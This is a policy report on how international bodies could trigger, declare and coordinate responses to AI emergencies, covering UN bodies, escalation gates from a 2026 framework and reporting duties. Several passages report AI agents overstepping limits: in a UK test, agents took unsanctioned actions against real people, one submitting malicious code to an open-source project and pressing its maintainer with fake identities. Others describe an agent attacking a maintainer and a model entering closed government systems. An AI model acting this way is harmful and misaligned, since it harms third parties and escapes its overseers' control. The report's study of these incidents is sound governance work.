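# How International Bodies Could Decide on AI Emergencies: Triggers, Procedures, Disclosure and Accountability

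## What an international AI emergency decision is, and who could take one today

An international AI emergency decision is a formal finding, by a body that governments have authorised, that an event involving artificial intelligence needs action across borders faster than ordinary diplomacy allows. In public health, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency, and did so for COVID-19 in January 2020. AI has no equivalent procedure. If an AI agent began breaking into hospital networks in thirty countries tonight, each government could act at home, the developer could switch off its model, and officials who know one another could talk by phone. But nobody would have the job of deciding quickly, on behalf of all countries, that the event was an international emergency.

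Most government rules for AI aim to prevent harm. The opinion essay *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* gives as examples the European Union's AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST and the G7's Hiroshima process. None of them settles who decides that an incident has become an international emergency. California, New York and the EU now also require companies to report AI incidents, but reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, according to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit.

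### Incident, emergency, crisis, declaration

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does. In this report, an *AI emergency* is an incident or threat that needs action across borders faster than ordinary procedures allow. A hiring system that discriminates against thousands of applicants over five years does a great deal of harm, but it is not an emergency because courts and regulators have time to deal with it. A model that has copied itself onto servers in several countries can be an emergency even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

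*Crisis* is a looser word than *emergency*. A May 2025 explainer on the term from The Future Society describes preparedness as using an international framework to stop hazards before they escalate. In that usage, a crisis is what a hazard becomes if nobody intervenes. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argue that framing decides whether people see an isolated failure or a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Two governments can therefore look at the same event and disagree, in good faith, about whether it is a crisis. This makes the word unsuitable for a formal procedure, which is one reason to reserve "emergency" for the condition a body tests for.

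A *declaration* is an authorised body's formal finding that an emergency exists, and it triggers consequences agreed beforehand, such as a duty to share data or a meeting within hours. Without that prior agreement, the finding is only a public statement.

Declaring an emergency and responding to one are separate jobs, and past crises have had one without the other. Chatham House's study of COVID-19 describes a declaration without a common response. After the WHO raised the alarm, Sweden relied on voluntary measures, China pursued "zero-COVID" and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. The WHO had no enforcement powers. The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 drew quite a good response without any declaration. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and no international institution had jurisdiction over it. Private security firms and the UK's new National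 Cyber Security Centre led the British response through informal contacts, and by the evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

An authoritative declaration is most useful to those outside the informal network of contacts, which internationally means most states. On the day of the WannaCry attack, some trusts in Britain's National Health Service shut down their own systems as a precaution "as they had not received central advice early enough", according to the same Chatham House study. People without good contacts had to guess at what others already knew. The first signs of an AI emergency, more than those of WannaCry, may look like an ordinary outage or hack, so whoever raises the alarm may have to do so before anyone can prove that an AI system is the cause.

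### Where the idea came from

The proposal for standing international machinery can be traced fairly clearly to a meeting in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024, where Chinese and Western scientists held the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists among the participants the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, and the governance scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins. Former heads of state joined for the later part. An earlier meeting in Beijing had drawn up red lines that AI development should not cross, and the Venice group wanted to work out how to enforce them.

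IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that each state first create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its borders. These authorities would then work together on a global contingency plan. An international body would bring them together and ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires", meaning warning conditions fixed in advance. The body could later set verification standards, with market access as the reward for compliance. In the long run, the signatories want a regime that prevents the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

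What the signatories left out is the decision itself. They provided for incident reports, tripwires and a plan, and for a body to convene the national authorities, but they named nobody who would declare that the plan is now in force. One can read the text as leaving each national authority to decide for itself, or as expecting them to decide jointly, and these would be very different institutions. (In fairness, the group was writing a consensus statement over three days, and the identity of the decision-maker is the kind of detail that breaks a consensus.)

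It is hard to tell how much the statement influenced governments. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements in forming policy, but he helped convene the meeting and so is hardly neutral. By December 2024 China's National Technical Committee 260, which writes cybersecurity standards, had released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) mentions the guide alongside the statement. The timing suggests that the statement may have influenced the guide, but does not prove it. The guide also covers only services inside China and does nothing for people in other countries.

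Scholars had the category on their list as well. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilization and emergency response
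- joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

The list helps in judging existing bodies, because people tend to expect one type of institution to do the job of another. In this scheme, a scientific panel supplies a base of knowledge, and the reviewers stress that it does not make recommendations. It would have to become a different kind of institution to sound an alarm.

### What the existing bodies may do

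**The UN's scientific panel.** The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to give all governments the same evidence. The Panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, centrally warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI capabilities. The Panel now plans to hold consultations and publish an annual report and thematic briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues. The briefs are the closest it has to a quick product, but they are written to explain issues, not to raise the alarm about a specific event. The Panel's members wrote that policymakers need evidence in order to govern, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the moment for useful action has passed. Emergency procedures are meant to deal with that gap, but the Panel has not been given one.

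**The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is the political forum that the Panel's reports inform. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. In the review's terms, it builds political consensus. Because it meets for two days and then not again for ten months, it can adopt an emergency procedure but cannot run one.

On paper, **the Security Council** is by far the strongest candidate. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it may determine that a threat to the peace exists, and it may then order measures that bind every member state. Such threats need not involve armed conflict: in 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one. The Charter would allow the same finding about an AI incident, unless one of the five permanent members vetoed it.

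In practice the Council has only begun to prepare. On 24 November 2026 it held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. According to the UN news report in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), an informal expert group on technology, peace and security had first met six days earlier, and a push by around 100 countries to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons had failed in Geneva the week before. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council it had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods for evaluating risk, and a multilateral framework for risk management under independent oversight. All three are preventive,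 and none is an emergency power. India suggested that AI tools and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate crises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026), but that proposal concerns using AI rather than governing it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that technology has sharply shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it. He concluded that the more urgent the situation, the more restraint states should show, to leave time for diplomacy (Xinhua, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技*, 2026). Most proposals for AI emergencies start from the same premise but conclude that decisions must come faster. Fu's worry is reasonable, because a hasty finding that blames an incident on the wrong state could do more damage than the incident.

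**The network of national AI safety institutes.** After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, several governments founded institutes to test advanced models, and the institutes formed an international network. They collaborate on benchmarks, evaluations and testing, and some have agreements with leading developers that give them access no one else outside the companies has. Chatham House calls the network the most viable future home for rapid-response teams and recommends expanding its mandate to include a formal role in crises, which it does not yet have. The network is also less stable than it appears. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that within two years of Bletchley, the British and American institutes had been renamed and the summit series had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. China was not a founding member of the network.

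Premier Li Qiang proposed the **World AI Cooperation Organization** in Shanghai in July 2025, with the city under consideration as its headquarters. The Chinese government said then that the organisation would promote joint innovation, narrow the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. The proposal did not include an emergency function. China has also not presented the organisation as a substitute for the UN. Fu told the Council in November that the UN should be the main channel for global technology governance, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

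None of the five has an emergency role for AI. An existing body could still handle some AI emergencies, because the harm would fall in a field that already has one. The WHO can declare a health emergency whether or not somebody used an AI model to design the pathogen. Chatham House notes that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis that could extend to shocks from AI. It also suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. The main gap is emergencies that fall in no sector or in several at once, most obviously a model out of its developer's control.

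### Where the decision should sit

People who want to fill the hole disagree about the seat, and the disagreement is partly about what the decision is for.

One argument for the UN is that an AI emergency may require action, such as disconnecting a service or inspecting a data centre, from countries that build no advanced models and have had little say in AI governance so far. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred belonged to none. In a TIME op-ed, summarised in NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Jon Truby argues for a UN-backed framework with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication. He thinks scattered national and corporate reactions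 would themselves be dangerous. The case against the UN is mostly about competence. Wilkinson and colleagues say it lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up, is losing money to spending cuts, and negotiates by consensus, which weakens agreements to what every state will accept.

Wilkinson and colleagues prefer to start with allies. Institutes in friendly countries already trust one another, and groupings like the G7 or the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership have agreements for sharing secrets. A team that can see a developer's logs on the first night will know more than a UN committee that has to ask for them. But the same Chatham House paper also draws a lesson from the 2008 financial crisis that weakens the case for starting with allies. Advanced economies wrote the rules that followed, and countries that had suffered from the spillovers had to live with those rules. An alarm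 from a group of US allies would repeat that pattern, and if the incident involved a Chinese model, Beijing would very likely treat the alarm as a move in the rivalry. Wilkinson and colleagues would answer that they are recommending the best available start and that a formal international organisation might come later. That is reasonable for rapid-response teams but much less convincing for a declaration, which is useful only if outsiders believe it.

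Another view is that only the US and Chinese governments matter, because the leading developers are in those two countries and no one else can order them to do anything. If both governments agree that an emergency exists, the order to stop a model can go out within hours. If either refuses, a finding by any other body may change little where it matters most. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had announced a channel for AI incidents, which is a first piece of such an arrangement. Wilkinson and colleagues had earlier claimed that the rivalry had brought talks to a standstill, which now looks too strong. The drawback of leaving decisions to two governments is that if both find an incident embarrassing, they can agree to keep it quiet, and the other 190 or so have no way of finding out.

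A new agency would avoid some of these choices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, able to respond rapidly as circumstances change. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, proposes an independent and globally representative agency that would keep a common evidence base and support shared testing standards, without licensing every model. A commentary in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, welcomes Altman's aim but warns that the world cannot wait a decade for states to ratify a treaty. Governments set up the IAEA faster than that. They adopted its statute in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. Even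 four years is a long time at the current pace of AI development, and it would still be unclear who makes emergency decisions in the meantime.

Much of the disagreement eases if different bodies can declare an emergency and respond to it, though each handover takes time. The institutes are best placed to establish what happened, the United States and China to make developers act, and the UN to inform everyone else in a way they might accept. Dividing the work this way doesn't help when the incident happens in an American or Chinese laboratory and the home government wants to keep it quiet. Under the allied and great-power arrangements, that government controls the first announcement. Under a UN arrangement, it would have no formal control over the announcement, but the UN would still depend on it for the facts.

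### Whether states would delegate it at all

Sceptics think this discussion is irrelevant because states will keep such a decision for themselves. Recent history supports them. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed the UN's role in AI at the 2024 Summit of the Future, there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious institutional changes. He had reason to hope for more, having been the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI when it drafted its report that year. He argues more generally that major change in global institutions requires a crisis: the First World War came before the League of Nations, the Second before the UN, and Hiroshima before the IAEA.

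Wilkinson and colleagues describe the political obstacles to international authority over AI. The US hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. China cannot accept verification that would let outsiders examine model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. The UN generally cannot override a sovereign state on technology, and the US withdrawal from the WHO shows that a state can take back even long-standing and fairly modest authority it has delegated.

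These arguments are strong against an international body with power to shut down models, but weaker against one that can only raise an alarm. A state can receive a warning without anyone opening model weights to inspectors, and it remains free to decide how to respond. States accepted that arrangement in health, where one official can declare an emergency. The American withdrawal counts against it, but most members stayed. Chesterman concedes that swift collective action sometimes happens, and gives the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as the example.

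The sceptics face a second difficulty, because their own theory of change gives a reason to draft the procedure now. If institutions come out of crises, a text that is ready when the crisis arrives has an enormous advantage. Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a family of greenhouse gases under the Montreal Protocol. A full draft had existed for years before the politics shifted, and governments then moved quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI agreements prepared the same way, in modular form and in calm conditions, with the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty put off until entry into force. Deferring those questions has a drawback, since governments will fight over them during an emergency. Even so, a government that rejects delegation today might accept it in the week after a disaster, when it would be hard to draft a procedure from scratch.

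The strongest reason for scepticism is that an international declaration may not reach the companies developing AI. Chesterman argues that a handful of private firms make many of the consequential decisions about advanced AI, including what to build and when to release it, while states hold power over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. An international declaration is addressed to states, so it affects a developer only if the developer's home government gives it legal force or the developer has agreed beforehand to follow it. If 190 states joined a procedure but the government hosting the laboratory did not, the members could warn the world about a runaway model but would have no way to get it switched off.

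## Setting the trigger: which events should reach the decision-makers

Before an international body can declare an AI emergency, somebody has to bring the event to its attention. A *trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges a company or a state to do so. Passing an incident up to the international level is called *escalation*. A trigger can also start a measure directly, such as halting a model, but this requires much stricter criteria than escalation does, because halting a model could shut down a service that hospitals depend on, while having experts review an event does little harm. The International Health Regulations separate notification from the decision to declare an emergency. A state must notify the WHO of any event that meets certain criteria, and only the WHO's Director-General can then determine that the event is an international emergency.

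### Eight gates, three outcomes

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at such a trigger for AI. It collects 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, and keeps eight. The paper drops intent as a criterion. Investigators can rarely establish in the first hours whether anyone meant harm, and the health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

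Assessors apply the criteria to an incident in order, as a series of gates. The assessment has three possible outcomes: *escalate*, which mobilises an international response; *alert*, which sends out information or offers support; and *discard*, which means no international action.

1. Was AI a cause? Assessors also record how confident they are. If the evidence is thin, the incident stays in the process while somebody investigates.
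2. Is the system in scope? The EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, so that severe incidents stay visible wherever they happen.
3. Has something happened that cannot wait? The list has three entries: expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of the weights of a model that would add significantly to the risk of misuse, if nobody has confirmed containment; and an AI system, or network of agents, that the developer cannot be sure of correcting or shutting down. Any of these means immediate escalation, even before anyone has confirmed harm.
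4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Assessors add together the harm from incidents that share a root cause and fall close together in time. The window is about 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 if they share a way of deploying AI (companion chatbots, for example), and 90 if the same behaviour turns up independently in different models.
5. How severe is the harm? Assessors sort it into categories such as physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, and score each category from 1 to 5. Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") in any one category means escalation.
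6. Does the spread of the incident require countries to work together? Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions is enough to escalate. So is harm that is still spreading across a border, if stopping it takes action abroad or if nobody can undo it. Other harm still spreading across a border produces an alert.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others, even though the incident itself is contained? If so, escalate.
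8. Was it a near miss? Assessors issue an alert if the averted harm would have reached Level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries. They discard whatever is left.

The list at the third gate matters most for emergencies. A developer that finds its model weights copied to an unknown server can see the theft but will probably never see what the thieves do with the weights. A rule that requires confirmed harm therefore relies on a report from someone who cannot confirm it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that by the time the harm becomes visible, it may be too late to intervene.

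At the seventh gate, which concerns permanent damage, Gomez and colleagues define a quantity *D*, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Assessors estimate it at four levels: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the society around it. If the responsible company has permanently lost control, *D* is 1 for everything that depends on control. In the first hours nobody knows *D*, so assessors use the worst value consistent with the first reports and revise it later. This default is sensible if the body can revise quickly, but a slow body could leave a worst-case guess in place for weeks.

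### Ten incidents through the gates

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework by applying its gates to ten publicly reported incidents and variants of them. Five were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded.

| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Severity, Level 4 |
| Mass sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Harm in twelve or more jurisdictions |
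| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Cross-border, irreversible harm |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severity of the whole cluster |
| Disinformation planted to enter AI training data | Escalate | Severity of the whole cluster |
| Exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
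| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| School shooting in Canada after OpenAI had flagged the attacker's chats | Discard | AI not a cause |

Most of these results look right, but they support the framework less strongly than the tally suggests. The planted disinformation was part of the Russian influence campaign, so the five escalations are closer to four separate cases.

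Two of the three discards also fit poorly with the framework's own rules. The second gate has no excluded domains, yet the test discarded the military targeting systems under a military exclusion, although they would otherwise have been the most severe case in the set. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "refer out" route for military incidents. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether the accused had used AI. Under the first gate, a case with such thin evidence should stay open for investigation, but the test discarded it. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status. I think it does if it is to be used in emergencies, because most early reports of an emergency will have similarly thin evidence.

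The severity scores are the least reliable part of the framework. In the paper's discussion of the test, the deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored Level 3 in several categories but did not reach Level 4 in any. The framework has no way to add up scores across categories, so both escalated only because the harm crossed borders. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the deepfakes reach Level 4 or 5 in aggregate, and the psychological harm reaches Level 4. If one team working without time pressure can score the same incident two ways, assessors in different governments will too. The descriptions of Level 4 rely on tangible outcomes, so they give little guidance on scoring distress or emotional dependence, and the scale gives no extra weight to harm done to children.

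The test is also a weak check for false alarms, because nearly all ten incidents were notable enough to make the news. The cross-border gate has no minimum severity. If a fraudster used a chatbot to write emails and cheated three people in France and two in Belgium out of €400 each, the incident would escalate under a literal reading, because AI was a cause and there was confirmed harm in two jurisdictions. An international body that applied the gate as written would quickly have more such cases than it could handle. A minimum severity, perhaps Level 3, would exclude most of them.

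### Why triggers miss things

Gomez and colleagues compared existing laws with their criteria and found four patterns that cause *under-detection*, meaning that serious incidents never set off the trigger.

Some triggers require confirmed harm. Under California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, the theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The law requires no injury when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

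Laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, but an assessor who looked at any one image would have found nothing that called for an international response. Grouping the incidents solves this in theory, but a single developer can reliably spot only technical links, such as a shared model or dataset. Finding links between companies requires a central body with data from all of them. Even that body would have missed the Russian campaign, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors pieced it together. The rolling windows are also a problem, because linked incidents that arrive too far apart are not grouped, and the framework cannot reopen an expired window when new evidence turns up.

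Legal wording can be hard to apply in a hurry. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a type of serious incident. A court can take two years to decide whether that has happened, so an engineer on a night shift needs a measurable proxy agreed on beforehand.

The last pattern is ongoing harm with no clear start or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around half a million people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues admit that their own framework handles this kind of harm badly. Any chatbot used worldwide will always satisfy the cross-border gate, so the harm either stays escalated, which makes escalation meaningless, or comes to be seen as normal and is ignored. They propose following the example of banks, which expect a certain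 level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses rise abnormally above it. For AI, that would mean agreeing on what to measure, measuring it continuously, and then setting a tolerance. OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish occasional snapshots of overlapping but different things, so even agreement on what to measure is some way off.

This last problem matters less for an emergency body. A steady harm to half a million people is very serious, but regulators can address it through ordinary procedures. A sudden doubling after a model update might require faster action, so the body needs to know about it.

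### Lists, questions and numbers

Health regulators have already seen a trigger fail because it was only a list. Until they were revised in 2005, the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report health threats, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan et al., 2007) traces the ten-year revision to outbreaks of plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995. The SARS outbreak of 2003 then confirmed that the old rules did not fit most new diseases.

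Annex 2 of the revised regulations combines a list with four questions:

- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
- Does it carry a significant risk of spreading to other countries?
- Is there a significant chance that governments will restrict travel or trade because of it?

Two yes answers oblige the state to notify the WHO. The threshold is low, since eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers lead to notification. An unusual event that is likely to spread can qualify before anybody knows how serious it is. States skip the questions and immediately report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. For other diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and the viral haemorrhagic fevers, states must always work through the questions, but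 do not necessarily have to notify.

SB 53 relies more on numbers. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An incident with 40 people dead or seriously injured and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold. It could still be reportable if it arose from stolen weights or a loss of control, where any death or injury is enough. The thresholds are clear, and a company can't easily dispute them afterwards. But they measure harm that has largely already happened, so they are a poor guide to whether a disaster is starting.

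The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in the financial sector, sets much lower thresholds. According to Gomez and colleagues, a major incident under DORA hits a critical service and crosses thresholds such as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, two or more member states affected, or more than €100,000 in financial impact. Firms must also add together related incidents within a rolling six-month period. Like the AI framework, DORA uses harm in two countries as a threshold, but only for incidents that hit a critical service.

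DORA's numerical thresholds work because a bank knows how many clients it has and how long its systems were down. An AI developer can count accounts, queries and stolen files, but usually not injuries. This suggests using numbers for what the reporting party can count, a short list for events so dangerous that one case is enough, and questions like those in Annex 2 for events nobody anticipated. The third gate of the AI framework is already a short list of this kind. The framework has no equivalent of Annex 2's second question because Gomez and colleagues dropped novelty as a separate criterion. They argued that other gates capture the parts of it that matter, but the health record is a reason to restore it.

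### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a body is deciding whether to halt an AI service that may be dangerous. Halting costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and if it is real, halting in time avoids a loss *L*. If the probability that the danger is real is *p*, carrying on costs *pL* on average. The body should therefore halt when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* exceeds the threshold *C/L*.

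The figures from here on are invented. Suppose a halt costs $200 million and the loss it could avoid is $10 billion. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance that the warning is real exceeds 2%. If a hundred separate warnings each have a 5% chance of being real, halting every time costs $20 billion and avoids an expected $50 billion in losses. That is clearly better than never halting, even though about 95 of the halts are needless. Most of the time, a body that follows this rule will appear to have halted by mistake, and its designers should tell governments so before the first false alarm.

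Besides the cost of the halt, each false alarm makes governments less willing to act on the next alarm. If that lost credibility is valued at another $300 million, *C* rises to $500 million and the threshold to 5%. This is the best argument for restraint, and it applies most strongly to public, disruptive measures. A confidential call to a few experts damages credibility much less. If the call costs $1 million and timely action depends on it, the threshold for making it is 0.01%.

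*L* is much harder to estimate than *C*. Suppose a real danger has a 90% chance of costing $1 billion and a 10% chance of costing $91 billion. The average loss is $10 billion, so the threshold is still 2%. A committee that reasons from the most likely figure, $1 billion, will set the threshold at 20%, ten times too high. A committee could also set the threshold too low by overestimating the chance of an extreme loss. Moving a single percentage point of probability from the $91 billion outcome to a $1 trillion one nearly doubles the average loss and lowers the threshold to about 1%. Nobody can say whether that one point should be a tenth of a point, or zero. For the worst dangers, then, the threshold depends largely on a guess about how likely and how large the extreme losses are. It is better to debate that guess in advance and write the result into a short list than to leave it to a committee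 during an emergency.

The body can also wait a day and check. Assume for now that the check shows for certain whether the danger is real. If it isn't, waiting costs nothing. If it is, the body loses a share *d* of *L* during the day and then still pays for the halt, so waiting costs *p*(*dL* + *C*) on average. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars, for a slow danger that does 10% of its damage in that day and a fast one that does 50%.

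| Probability that the danger is real | Halt now | Never halt | Check first, slow danger | Check first, fast danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 100 | 12 | 52 |
| 5% | 200 | 500 | 60 | 260 |
| 20% | 200 | 2,000 | 240 | 1,040 |

Under the simple rule, the body would halt at a 5% chance of real danger, but if the danger is slow, checking first has a lower expected loss. At 1%, the body would do nothing under the simple rule, and checking again has a lower expected loss. At 20%, it should halt without waiting, even if the danger is slow. These results depend on the quality of the check. In the 5% case with a slow danger, waiting is no longer better once the check misses a real danger about a third of the time.

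Gomez and colleagues prefer worst-case estimates for a related reason. They cite the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when consequences are uncertain and one choice is irreversible, keeping the other choice open has extra value. This favours a day's halt, because a halt can usually be reversed and the spread of stolen weights cannot. It would favour waiting if the proposed measure were permanent, such as destroying a model.

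### A real case: the UK test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine Mythos 5 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs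 within about an hour. It has found no real-world harm from the incident.

AI was plainly a cause, and the system was in scope. The event involved no weapon and no theft of weights, which leaves only loss of control to consider at the gate for events that cannot wait. AISI could and did shut the agents down. In the ten-incident test, Gomez and colleagues let the coding agent that attacked a maintainer pass this gate because somebody could still intervene, and the same reasoning applies here. That reasoning is not entirely comfortable, because the gate considers whether anyone can intervene but not whether anyone is watching. The activity had begun on 25 July, and for three days the people who could have stopped it did not know that they needed to.

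The incident belongs to a pattern. Anthropic has reported separate tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. Anthropic only began disclosing those incidents on 30 July, so on 28 July AISI had no public report to connect with its case. AISI's case adds almost no harm to the total across these incidents. It also falls below the thresholds for severity, cross-border spread and permanent damage, because no harm has been confirmed in any country and nothing was still spreading after the shutdown.

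The remaining gate is the one for near misses. Malicious code in widely used software could reach Level 4, depending on how many people install it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay of the test in simulation, which found similar results in models from other providers, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. The outcome is an alert, which seems right because other developers and testers needed to know and there was nothing left for an emergency body to halt.

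An assessor on the morning of 28 July might have reached a different conclusion. Until AISI had reviewed all the runs, which took hours and days, nobody could rule out that another project had accepted malicious code. Under the worst-case rule, the incident could have started as an escalation and been downgraded to an alert later. The framework would therefore need a quick way to stand people down, which Gomez and colleagues do not describe.

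Other triggers give different results for the same facts. Under SB 53, the incident would probably not count as critical, since nobody was hurt and the model deceived a maintainer, not its developer. Under questions modelled on Annex 2, Britain would have had to notify because two answers would be yes, even without any finding of harm. AISI called the behaviour new, and people in any country can download open-source code.

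If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had harmed users in two countries, the incident would have escalated. AISI says that in several of its cases, human vigilance only narrowly prevented a worse outcome, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

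## Getting reports in: duties, deadlines and alert channels

Even a well-drafted trigger has no effect until someone who knows about an event reports it. In AI, that person usually works for the developer, which holds the logs, the model weights and the records of what users typed, while everyone else sees only the effects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. Australian officials might have spotted the intrusion, but they would have struggled to tell whether the intruder was an AI model or whether it was also inside other governments' systems, both of which OpenAI was in a position to check.

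The developer also has the least reason to report. A report can lead to an investigation, lawsuits, lost customers and an order to switch off a product, all of which fall on the developer. Most of the benefit goes to strangers, such as a hospital abroad that patches its network in time. An international body therefore needs to get reports from developers who would rather not send them, and to have another way of learning about events that developers don't report.

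### How health and nuclear bodies find out

Under the International Health Regulations, every state keeps an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When national authorities hear of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it. If it meets the criteria in Annex 2, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, and then keep sending laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths. The 24 hours start only when the assessment ends, which can be days after the authorities first hear of the event. A state must also report signs of a danger outside its own territory, such as a sick traveller, so a neighbour can alert the WHO before the affected state does.

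The WHO may act on unofficial reports from doctors, newspapers or websites without waiting for official ones. It says more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from such sources. Before acting on a report, it must ask the state concerned to verify it. The state must send an initial reply within 24 hours, along with whatever information it has. If the event might be an international emergency, the WHO offers to help assess it. If the state declines, the WHO may share what it knows with other states if the risk is large enough to justify it. It has no power to send in investigators without the state's consent.

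The WHO did not need a notification to start asking China about COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day, and they replied on 3 January, later than the regulations allowed.

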